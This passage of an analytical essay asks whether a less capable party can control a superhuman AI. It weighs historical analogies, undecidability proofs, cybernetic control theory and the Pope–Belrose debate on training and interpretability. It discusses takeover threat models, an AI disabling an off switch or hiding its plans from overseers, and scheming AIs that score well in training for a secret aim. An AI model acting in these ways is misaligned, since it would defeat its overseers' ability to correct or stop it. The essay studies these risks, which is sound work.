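Even a dictator depends on soldiers and tax collectors. An AI would at first depend on people to supply its electricity and replace its broken chips, and this could strongly restrain it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that human influence would fade as machines became better alternatives to people in almost every role, even if no AI planned a takeover. People can also come to depend on AIs. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes AI agents that work their way into power grids and financial systems, where people would find it hard to switch them off.

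AI Impacts records an objection to this. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular jobs, and it doesn't seem to have taken power away from them. That is true, but people still choose where a navigation app takes them. The objection is much weaker for a system that also chooses the goals, or one that its owners have come to depend on too much to replace.

Rough equality of ability is the one restraint on people that a superhuman AI would escape by definition. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that even the weakest man could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. People could still join forces against the AI, and at first they would own nearly everything. But the AI would be better than people at discovering plots and persuading some of the plotters to change sides.

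Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers states and large corporations as a more hopeful precedent. They are already superhuman agents in the sense that they combine the knowledge of so many people that they can do things no individual can. People control them to some extent, usually by getting a similarly powerful body to reward or punish them, as the European Union does with its laws on social media companies. Bowkis suggests setting AIs against each other in the same way, for instance by having two argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but accepts that the judge may not be able to follow very powerful debaters.

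Corporations are also easier to control because they consist of people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them, which would not be true of a fully non-human corporation. A company may employ 100,000 people, but its employees have to be able to understand a fraud to carry it out, and some of them will report it. A large share of frauds come to light through employees' tips. A company made up of copies of one AI might have no employees who would report a fraud.

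Dividing power works less well when the parties are copies of each other. Suppose a thief can corrupt a guard one time in ten. Three guards who decide independently will all give in only once in 1,000 attempts, but three copies of the same guard, facing the same offer, might all give in once in ten. If rival AIs had different aims and could not make a deal with each other, divided power could restrain them better than it restrains people, because a superhuman watcher could follow what a superhuman suspect was doing. If they could make a deal, the overseers would face several superhuman opponents.

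Gans models a "jungle" economy in which the stronger take from the weaker. An overseer loses everything to an AI if the AI wants something different, is stronger, and wants more than the overseer and everyone weaker possess. The model rules out alliances among the weak, which were the protection Hobbes had in mind. Gans then argues that an AI seeking more power would have to switch on another AI that specialises in acquiring it. The first AI would have the same problem controlling the second that people have controlling AI, so it would hold back. This reason for restraint applies only if an AI can't improve itself directly, as Gans assumes.

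### Mothers and infants

Hinton thinks the only model of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" is a mother with her baby. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. The baby's cry works only because the mother already cares. Evolution produced most of that care, and relatives and the law add some pressure, but the baby did nothing to bring it about.

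The baby does not control its mother in the sense of being able to set her goals, correct her or stop her. It gets its vaccination however loudly it objects. Hinton implies as much when he says that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". TechCentral.ie quotes the remark in a column that criticizes the comparison as sexist for assuming that care is feminine. For control, the bigger problem is that an overseer who can't dismiss an agent depends entirely on its good will.

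Even so, the example counts against the idea that greater intelligence always leads to domination. Most parents make great sacrifices for years to care for a helpless and much less intelligent being. A superhuman AI would not inherit that disposition, since it would have no evolutionary history of raising children. It might pick up some human attitudes from the writing it learns from, but it could know how people feel about their children without feeling the same way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also notes that people will control many aspects of how they build new agents. Shared nature could therefore be the weakest restraint on an AI or the strongest, depending on whether developers can reliably produce the attitudes they want and check that they have.

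### Too slow or too simple to give orders

Employees often obey a chief executive they disagree with, as Aguirre remarked on the podcast Clearer Thinking. His story of the slow chief executive, introduced earlier and retold in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), is meant to show that this authority can disappear even when the staff mean well. The executive runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so he misses almost 17 days of its work during eight hours of sleep. His staff can't wait that long for every decision, so they find ways around him and gradually take over running the company.

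The East India Company, which governed much of India from an office in London, had a milder version of this problem around 1800. Letters took about half a year by ship, and the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered territory that the directors in London did not want. But London recalled him in 1805, and in 1858 the British government ended the company's rule in India. London was too slow to control many decisions, but it kept the power to dismiss the people who made them, partly because the men in India still needed London for their careers and reinforcements.

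Slow human overseers of an AI can pause it while they sleep, an option that Aguirre's executive lacks. But they would have to accept the delay. A company that pauses its AI for 16 hours a day loses two-thirds of the AI's working time, and its competitors may not pause theirs.

Even if the AI waited for instructions, people would still have difficulty giving it useful ones. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes that humans obey the ants and asks what the ants could usefully tell them to do. In one of his imagined memoirs, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants can't forbid anteater farms because they have no concept of a farm.

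Stricter rules prevent such disasters but make the humans much less useful. If the humans may only give advice, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infectious disease. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a fungicide, so the fungus spreads. In another memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, which means the council is really making the decisions.

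People are better placed than ants because they can ask questions and learn from the answers. A patient can sensibly ask for a cure without knowing how the drug works. Conitzer considers whether people could learn to understand anything important that a superintelligence knew, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could. He also points out that many alignment researchers may have a more modest AI in mind. His argument is strongest against instructions about things people can't yet imagine, and much weaker against an instruction to cure malaria.

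### How far the comparison carries

Colonial conquest seems to show what happens when none of these restraints is present. The Spaniards who defeated the Aztec Empire did not fear Aztec courts and felt little obligation to people they regarded as heathens. They needed allies, but they found them among the empire's subjects and enemies, so divided power worked against the Aztecs instead of protecting them. The Spaniards had better weapons and brought diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity, but they were not more intelligent. The conquest is therefore quite good evidence that a stronger party can do great harm when nothing restrains it, but poor evidence about intelligence.

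Civilian control of armies is a weak precedent for controlling a superhuman AI. Generals obey partly because they need other soldiers and might lose a revolt, whereas a superhuman AI might need nobody and expect to win. Corporations are a weak precedent too, because they rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. When a weaker party directs a stronger one, it is nearly always because the stronger party needs help, has a rival of similar strength, or wants to serve. As an AI becomes more capable relative to people, it tends to stop needing their help, and it will have no rival of similar strength unless other AIs keep up.

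This makes the human record a bad basis for confidence, but it does not show that control must fail. If developers could shape an AI's aims and check the result, which no employer can do with a person, they would rely less on the restraints that weaken. They would have to do this while they could still switch the AI off, because discovering a hidden aim later would raise $p$ only after $q$ had fallen to zero.

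## Has anyone proved that a lesser intelligence cannot control a greater one?

Nobody has proved this, although several papers contain theorems that sound like it. A proof would settle the question, which the human record leaves open, and would make it rather pointless to shape an AI's aims or read its plans. The best-known candidate is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published in its final form in 2021. It builds on a 1936 proof by Alan Turing about programs that never finish.

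### From halting to harm

A program halts if it eventually stops. It is often easy to tell whether a program will halt, but not always. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that there isn't one, so nobody knows whether this program halts.

Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halt" and halting if it is "loop". The checker's answer about this program is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

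Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Suppose there is a checker, called Harm, that correctly decides for any program and any input whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if $T$ finishes. It therefore harms people if $T$ halts on $I$, and otherwise it doesn't.
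4. Anyone with the harm checker could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether $T$ halts. In symbols, $\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I))=\text{true}$ exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
5. Turing showed that no method can do this for every $T$ and $I$, so the harm checker cannot exist.

The paper then assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. The paper defines containing such a machine as stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. Doing this would require a harm checker, so no algorithm can contain the machine in every case.

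A more general result, Rice's theorem, covers almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell the two groups apart in every case. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever deceive anyone, although one can check whether a program's code is longer than 100 lines.

These theorems rule out less than they seem to. HaltHarm's last line openly does something harmful, so an overseer could refuse to run any program with such a line, without asking whether $T$ halts. He would sometimes block a program that would never have reached its last line. The paper's definition of containment doesn't allow that mistake, but most people guarding a superhuman AI would happily make it. More generally, a checker may be able to avoid ever approving a harmful program if it can answer "don't know" and the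 overseer treats that as a no, though he may then turn away a great many useful programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people who settle for approximate answers would have to tolerate an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Their claim has also become a little more modest. In the 2016 abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called containment impossible, but in the 2021 abstract they called only "total containment" impossible. A small error rate might be good enough for programs picked at random, but an AI that wrote its own programs could look for the ones that the checker gets wrong.

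### The proof works for stupid programs too

The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent, and HaltHarm could be a few lines long. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* acknowledges that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, and that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war.

The theorem also holds when the checker is the more intelligent party. A superhuman AI could not write a perfect harm checker for all the programs that a bad human programmer might produce. If the theorem showed that a lesser intelligence cannot control a greater one, it would also show the reverse. Turing thought that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who strictly follows instructions is in effect a universal computer, so the theorem would even apply to clerks, although offices do manage them.

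A problem can be impossible to solve in general but solvable in particular cases, as the paper's own example of a hard problem shows. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts, among programs with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. When the paper came out, the best known candidate with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 other five-state machines that nobody had managed to prove never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining machines and proved that the candidate was the winner. However, it took decades to understand these machines, which have only ten rules each, and nobody has settled the six-state case.

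### One safe machine would be enough

The main reply to the proof is that overseers need only one AI that they can show to be safe, not a way to judge every possible program. A program that prints the time and stops is safe, and its author can prove it without a general method. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every question in arithmetic, but mathematicians still prove particular theorems. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same reply in a passage that Yampolskiy (2022) quotes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell writes that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a machine that might as well have arrived from outer space, but that people get to design the machine.

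Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. Engineers prove that some programs behave correctly, for example in train scheduling, but only when the programs and their inputs are very restricted. The paper argues that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted, because its designers would write it in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and feed it data about the whole world.

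A program can be proved to meet its specification even if it is written in a Turing-complete language. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, did this for code written in C. But seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and a precise specification. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody has written down precisely what it means to do no harm. These obstacles are serious, but they do not depend on what Turing proved.

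Yampolskiy accepts the reply in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. A leading AI conference attracts some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he infers that about 1 percent of researchers care about safety. Even if those researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates, they have only about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91 percent of cases, people would face "an arbitrary AI". But conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI. The argument also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. An AI from a careless company may be dangerous and hard to understand, but it is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out establishing what one particular program does.

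### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to turn the main reply into a design. They accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AIs only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. The property they care about most is halting, which an ordinary neural network already has because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops.

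If a network always halts and its input is $L$ bits long, someone could in principle run it on all $2^L$ possible inputs and have a "judge" function approve or reject each output. Whether the network always satisfies the judge is therefore decidable, but checking every input is infeasible even for short texts. A 300-bit input, about 37 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

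Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless stock answer, so every output it releases is acceptable to the judge. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce 1.3, which is not a valid probability, so a final step forces every answer to lie between 0 and 1. This step guarantees a valid probability, but it doesn't make the network any better at recognising cats.

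The same gap exists with harm. Suppose a superhuman AI proposes a new drug. Whether the drug is safe depends on what it does in people's bodies over many years, and nobody has a function that computes this from the drug's formula. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The filter moves the problem of control from the AI to the judge, which would have to recognise harm in a superhuman AI's proposals that the judge's designers may not understand.

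Halting is also a weak form of safety. A program can do terrible damage in one second and then stop. It is easy to guarantee, too, because the operator can cut any program off after a fixed number of steps, as chatbot companies already do with overlong answers. The guarantee disappears when someone puts a model in a loop, so that it keeps acting and reacting until it decides that it has finished. AI agents work like this, and Melo and colleagues suggest giving them either a step counter or a kind of mortality. In one version, an AI that reaches state $s$ at time $t$ has utility

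$$U(t,s)=R(s)-\alpha e^{\beta t},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and the second term is a cost that grows with time. If the reward can never exceed 100, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1 per hour, the cost exceeds any possible reward after about 46 hours, and the AI should want to stop.

The AI will stop only if it really has this utility function. Melo and colleagues set out to deal with AIs that end up pursuing a goal other than the one they were given, so this solution assumes part of what it is meant to achieve. A step counter that the AI cannot alter doesn't have that flaw. Even with such a counter, a decidable question may take too long to answer. They mention $2^{80}$ as a tractable limit, but a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 38 million years to make that many. They acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make an AI aligned.

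Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though in the worst case the work would be impractical. But he uses a theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. He argues that this matters because an AI that rewrites itself may become any of them. He also applies Rice's theorem to the changes an AI makes to itself, and shows that no general algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change.

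He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. The theorem doesn't support that. A system could learn new facts every day but give all its answers through a fixed device that can only print "yes" or "no". Its behaviour would keep changing, but we could still prove that it will never print anything else. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but overseers could still permit only the changes they can check.

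Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first. He argues that any supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. But a supervisor can require the AI to supply a proof with each change, and a small, simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. He counts such methods as sacrifices because each gives up some of the AI's freedom to change, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. That seems right, and it makes his result a claim about what people must give up to control an AI.

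### Yampolskiy's wider case

The halting problem is only one part of Yampolskiy's argument, which starts with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally establish that a problem is solvable before they spend heavily on it, he writes, and nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence. It is reasonable to demand that a company show this before building one, just as an engineer has to show that a bridge will stand before anyone drives across it. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't establish that it is impossible, which would need its own proof. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single working method would refute it.

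Yampolskiy tries to meet that burden by distinguishing four kinds of control. He illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym, because it has decided that the passenger needs the exercise.

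He claims that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This is true, but it would be equally true of a simple voice-operated appliance. An army doesn't lose control of a soldier when a sergeant gives him a meaningless order. If control means setting goals and reliably having them met, an order that sets no goal can't be a counterexample.

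His case against delegated control is better. A car that decides where its passengers should go controls them, even if it decides in their interest. He regards the other two kinds as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But he also says that people could accept a less capable AI in exchange for more control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and only somewhat risky. Many of his opponents hope for roughly this. He rejects it for superintelligence because he thinks partial safety is worthless when everyone's survival is at stake.

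The claim that a controller must be at least as intelligent as what it controls rests mainly on an argument about prediction. Yampolskiy argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This shows at most that nobody could predict *all* of its decisions. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can confidently predict that they will lose. An overseer who knows that an AI will stop when told to has similarly predicted one important decision without being able to make any of the others.

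Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. It will take experiments to find out whether overseers can use such checks on most of what a superhuman AI does.

Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from many other fields, arguing that controlling AI would require solving problems that nobody can solve. Several of these results concern a different question. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system that turns individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem makes it harder to say whose wishes an AI should follow, but it has no bearing on whether the AI would follow them. Yampolskiy also cites the physicist David Wolpert's proof that no two distinguishable devices can control each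 other. This rules out mutual control, but people who hope to control an AI usually want only one-way control.

Much of the case against Yampolskiy comes from blog posts and forum comments, and he quotes much of it himself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, writes that people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, so early failure is weak evidence of a problem's difficulty. Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks from AI, argues that the principal-agent problem is easier with AI than with people because designers can set an artificial agent's internal structure and goals "at will". He put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90 percent, then lowered it to 80 percent out of respect for people who disagreed.

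The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter take a middle position that seems more sensible. They say that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible *if it is trying to escape*, but that its designers have the advantage of deciding what it tries to do. Designers can't yet choose a system's goals freely, because training does not let anyone simply write a goal into the weights. But none of Yampolskiy's proofs shows that designers must fail to give a system the goals they intend.

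### Enough responses for every disturbance

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that is actually about control. W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, called it the law of requisite variety. Under this law, only variety in a controller's responses can offset variety in what disturbs the system. Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. The first column below gives the temperature that the weather alone would produce, and the others show the effect of each response.

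| Weather alone | Do nothing | Cool by 5° | Cool by 10° | Cool by 15° |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20° | **20°** | 15° | 10° | 5° |
| 25° | 25° | **20°** | 15° | 10° |
| 30° | 30° | 25° | **20°** | 15° |
| 35° | 35° | 30° | 25° | **20°** |

With all four responses, the gardener can always get 20 degrees. If the equipment can only do nothing or cool by 10 degrees, the best available policy leaves the greenhouse at 20 degrees on some days and 25 on others. In general, if $D$ is the number of disturbances and $R$ the number of responses, the number of different outcomes is at least

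$$\frac{D}{R}.$$

Here that is 4 divided by 2. By the same formula, if an AI has 1,000 possible moves and its overseer has 10 possible responses, the AI could produce at least 100 different outcomes, and the overseer might find only one of them acceptable.

The formula applies only if the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The table meets this condition because no temperature appears twice in any column. But if the gardener can carry the plants down to a cellar that is always at 20 degrees, that one response deals with all four kinds of weather, and would deal with 400. An off switch is like the cellar, because switching an AI off has much the same result whatever it was about to do. The number of moves available to the AI therefore doesn't matter unless one of them is to disable the switch. The drawback is that an AI does no useful work while it is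 off, just as plants don't grow much in a cellar.

An overseer who can choose what an AI is able to do can also reduce the number of disturbances. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that Yampolskiy once suggested allowing a confined AI to answer only yes or no. This gives the AI two options at a time, but 20 answers can form more than a million sequences, so the restriction weakens with use. Yampolskiy now argues that a superintelligence would need an enormous variety of responses to cope with the real world, and that nobody could limit its output without taking away that variety. This is plausible for an AI that runs a country but less so for one that forecasts the weather, which may have to consider countless states of the atmosphere but only has to publish some temperatures.

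Ashby also identified a problem for controllers that learn only from their own errors. A thermostat responds to the weather only after the room has become too warm or too cold, so it can never keep the temperature perfectly constant. An overseer who judges an AI only by its results has the same problem, and might not survive the first large error. A gardener who reads the forecast can act before the temperature changes, and an overseer who could read an AI's plans could also act in advance. This supports those who say control fails because overseers cannot read the minds they control. But Touchette and Lloyd, whom Yampolskiy cites, proved a limit on what such reading can achieve. Each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce a system's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, by at most one bit more than the controller could have managed without it.

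### Whether a controller needs a model

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem that people usually summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. This argument would be strong if "model" meant a copy detailed enough to reproduce the AI's thinking.

The theorem uses the word in a much weaker sense. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response and $Z$ the outcome that follows from the two. A good regulator, by Conant and Ashby's definition, makes the entropy of $Z$ as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways and gets different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing better. If the outcomes are all the same, the extra responses are needless. The simplest of the best regulators therefore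 has one response for each state, so that

$$R=h(S)$$

for some function $h$. This function is the "model". For the gardener it is a list of four rules, such as cooling by 10 degrees when the weather would produce 30. The gardener needn't know anything about what causes weather.

The function can even be constant. A gardener who always carries the plants to the cellar is a perfect regulator by this definition, although his "model" contains no information about the weather. The definition also measures how predictable the results are, not how good, so a greenhouse that is always at a lethal 60 degrees counts as perfectly regulated. And because the theorem covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, it implies nothing about an overseer who is slightly worse than the best but good enough.

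Overseers can reduce the number of states they need a response for by limiting what an AI can do, and they can group together states that call for the same response. They might need to know only whether the AI is trying to copy itself to another computer, not how it writes proofs. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the system's true state. An AI that wanted to escape, unlike the weather, would have a strong reason to hide what it was about to do.

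## What can be done to an AI that cannot be done to a person?

An employer who suspects a cashier of stealing can question, watch or dismiss her. If the cashier were an AI, the employer could also test a thousand copies of it, restore it to an earlier state or retrain it until it stopped stealing.

Quintin Pope compared controlling AIs with controlling people in 2023 and concluded that AIs would probably be much easier to control. Later that year he and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, developed the argument in an essay called "AI is easy to control". Pope's comparison divides the methods of control into prompting, training and what he calls cognitive interventions.

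| Method | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (shaping what it perceives) | Offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals | The overseer controls everything it reads, and can try many versions without its knowing |
| Training (shaping how it learns) | Parenting, schooling and propaganda | The overseer chooses all the data and decides how to score every action |
| Cognitive interventions (changing its thinking directly) | Crude measures, such as getting someone drunk | The overseer can change its activations while it works |

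Prompting covers most of what people do to influence one another. But someone prompting an AI can restart the conversation as often as she likes and keep the wording that works, while a salesman gets only one chance to make a first impression on a customer. She can also use the model's activations to search for the words that will influence that model most.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that controlling an AI's surroundings will always be so useful. He points out that a person can lie in bed, stare into space and work out something new about string theory. If an AI could do the same, its overseers could not control its ideas just by choosing what it read.

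Some of the advantages Pope describes come from law and custom and have little to do with access to a mind. Employers threaten and deceive their staff far less than they could, partly because staff can sue or leave. An AI can't sue, so its developers can try any threat or trick. Byrnes expects more people to come to think it unethical to build only AIs that have no rights or aspirations of their own. Laws protecting AIs would remove part of the developers' advantage, though copying an AI would still be technically easy.

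Users can prompt an AI too. A developer may train a chatbot never to insult people, and a user may then find a prompt that makes it do so, which is known as a jailbreak. Pope doesn't count this as evidence that AIs are hard to control, because the user is controlling the model. He compares anyone who disagrees to a spectator at a ping-pong match who decides that the balls have an inherent tendency to reverse direction. Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's post, replies that the developer wanted a model that would behave well whatever anyone typed, and failed to get one. If control means setting goals for a system and reliably having them met, Marks is right that the developer failed. A model that obeys whoever prompted it last is easy to control in Pope's sense, but its owner can't rely on it to keep to the owner's goals when other people use it.

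### Experiments on copies

Pope also expects research on controlling AIs to advance much faster than research on controlling people. Suppose a supermarket wants to know whether a warning notice deters cashiers from stealing. It has to compare cashiers who saw the notice with cashiers who didn't, and the two groups will differ in many other ways. It can't test the same cashier twice, because she will remember the first test. Researchers can run the same AI from the same saved state with and without the notice, so they can be much more confident that the notice caused any difference.

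A method that works on one AI also works on all its copies. Pope imagines a process that costs $50 million and makes its subject perfectly controllable. Nobody would spend that much on one employee, but it would be well worth spending on an AI that a company could copy as often as it liked.

Developers can also test an AI in millions of situations after training it. If it passes a million independent tests without failing, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 3 in a million. Employers have no comparable estimate for their employees. But an AI that fails 3 times in a million would still fail about 3,000 times in a billion requests, and the estimate applies only if the requests resemble the tests.

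People have been controlling one another for thousands of years, and Pope accepts that this gives human control a head start. Still, in 2023 he thought it plausible that AIs were already about as controllable as people. He noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, spent nearly all its time working for the company for nothing, which most people would not willingly do. But simple machines that cannot refuse also work for nothing, so GPT-4's unpaid work is little evidence of what a system would do if it could refuse.

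### Changing the cause of a behaviour

*AI is easy to control* puts the risk that AI causes human extinction at only about 1 percent. Much of its case is based on training and on what Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, called the white box argument. An AI's overseers can read and change every weight in it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and electrodes can reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons.

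Imagine a very simple AI that sells used cars and lies about their mileage. It understates the mileage by $wx$ thousand miles, where $w$ is a weight and $x$ is 1 if the car has no service history and 0 if it has one. The weight is 10, so the AI takes 10,000 miles off any car whose history the buyer can't check. Its overseers know the true mileages, and they measure the error and its slope as

$$E=(wx)^2,\qquad \frac{dE}{dw}=2wx^2.$$

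For a car with no service history, the error is 100 and the slope is 20. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, the first step moves the weight from 10 to 8, and the AI takes off 8,000 miles. After ten steps, it takes off about 1,100. The overseers could do this without knowing what the weight was for. In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight at once, so gradient descent can adjust the weights that produced the lie even if nobody knows which ones they are.

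A human salesman who lies to customers is harder to correct than an AI with the same habit. His employer can fine him whenever a customer complains, but can't weaken the connections in his brain that produced the lie. After being fined, he might become honest, or he might learn to lie only to customers who would never find out.

Some ways of training an AI are closer to the employer's position. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes local search, which tries small changes to a model until one improves its performance, then repeats. With a single weight of 10, the overseers could easily try 9 and 11, find that 9 produces smaller lies, and continue from there. But testing every weight separately in a network with a billion of them would take at least a billion runs. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight with roughly as much computation as running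 the network a few times.

Belrose argues that something like gradient descent already shapes people. The brain's reward system directly strengthens or weakens neural connections, and it reliably gives people empathy for their friends and a desire for revenge on those who hurt them. With AIs, she writes, "we are the innate reward system". If crude signals produce such dependable motives in people, the much more detailed signals used on AIs might produce motives that are at least as dependable.

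Byrnes replies that evolution produced human kindness. He thinks the innate drives behind compassion might fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines would be. Rewarding an AI for answers that people like teaches it the preferences of adults instead of these drives. The two differ much as an adult's sense of humour differs from the brain mechanism that makes people laugh. The human example therefore supports the idea that direct changes to a brain can produce good motives, but it doesn't show which changes developers should make.

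He would also remain pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. An ambitious company might decide that the best way to get something done was to build an AI that badly wanted it done, and others might build one just to see what happened.

### Training without understanding

Byrnes is tired of arguments about whether an AI is a black box or a white box, and he suggests two facts that everybody should accept. Anyone training a language model can inspect all its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even to a mouse. Yet if the model answers "apple" to a question, satisfactorily explaining why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades. If an aeroplane pitched to the left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why much sooner.

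People make two different arguments from this kind of access and often confuse them. Pope and Belrose claim that this access makes training more powerful, even if nobody understands the network. Others hope that overseers will come to understand the network well enough to find and remove a bad intention.

Nate Soares (2023), writing as So8res in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, criticised the second argument. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superhuman AI for many years. He agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but said that slow progress in understanding them undermined it. He said he had only skimmed the essay. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood its point, which was that optimising a system from the inside gives better control than optimising it from the outside, whether or not anyone knows how the system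 works. Belrose has written that running gradient descent on a network costs essentially nothing, and that she thinks this is sufficient.

So Soares's objection mostly doesn't apply to the argument about training. It is much stronger against the hope of removing bad intentions by hand, which depends on how much of an AI's thinking interpretability tools can reveal. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has the understanding or precision to remove the parts of an AI that make things up. They expect the deceptive parts to be even harder to remove.

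Soares's second objection is about timing. He expects people could eventually learn enough about AIs to align them, but would first learn how to make them more capable. A researcher who understands how a network works will notice that it does some of the same work twice, and a more efficient design is worth a lot of money. Developers would then have to stop making AIs more capable until alignment research caught up. Belrose also thinks alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, but she concludes that a pause would damage alignment research by leaving researchers with only weak models to study.

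### Good behaviour from a bad motive

Training without understanding can leave a fault in place if the training examples never reveal it. Suppose the overseers of the AI that sells cars train it only on cars with service histories. Then $x$ is always 0, so the error and the slope are also 0, and the weight stays at 10 however long the training lasts. The AI gets a perfect score in training but will still lie about the first car it sells without a history.

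Belrose writes that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because everything the AI computes enters the calculation. If the AI were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would use part of the network without improving its score, and training would tend to replace it with something useful. This is plausible for a bad habit that serves no purpose. Many training methods also shrink every weight a little at each step. Even with a slope of 0, the car seller's weight would fall from 10 to about 3.7 after 100 steps if it shrank by 1 percent a step.

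However, a bad motive might be useful in training. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, imagines an AI that wants something unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well for now to get it. Its secret aim is then the reason for its good score, so training would make it better at scoring well but would put no pressure on that aim to change.

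Pope thinks training is unlikely to produce such an AI. He argues that neural networks favour short chains of computation, because a short chain can fit into a network's layers in more ways than a long one. An AI that has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its secret aim needs a longer chain than an AI that simply behaves well. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) also reject the argument that AIs will probably scheme because so many different aims could lead them to do so. Similar reasoning would imply that networks memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more possible networks do that than learn the general rule, but in practice networks often learn the rule. This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't establish that scheming will be rare.

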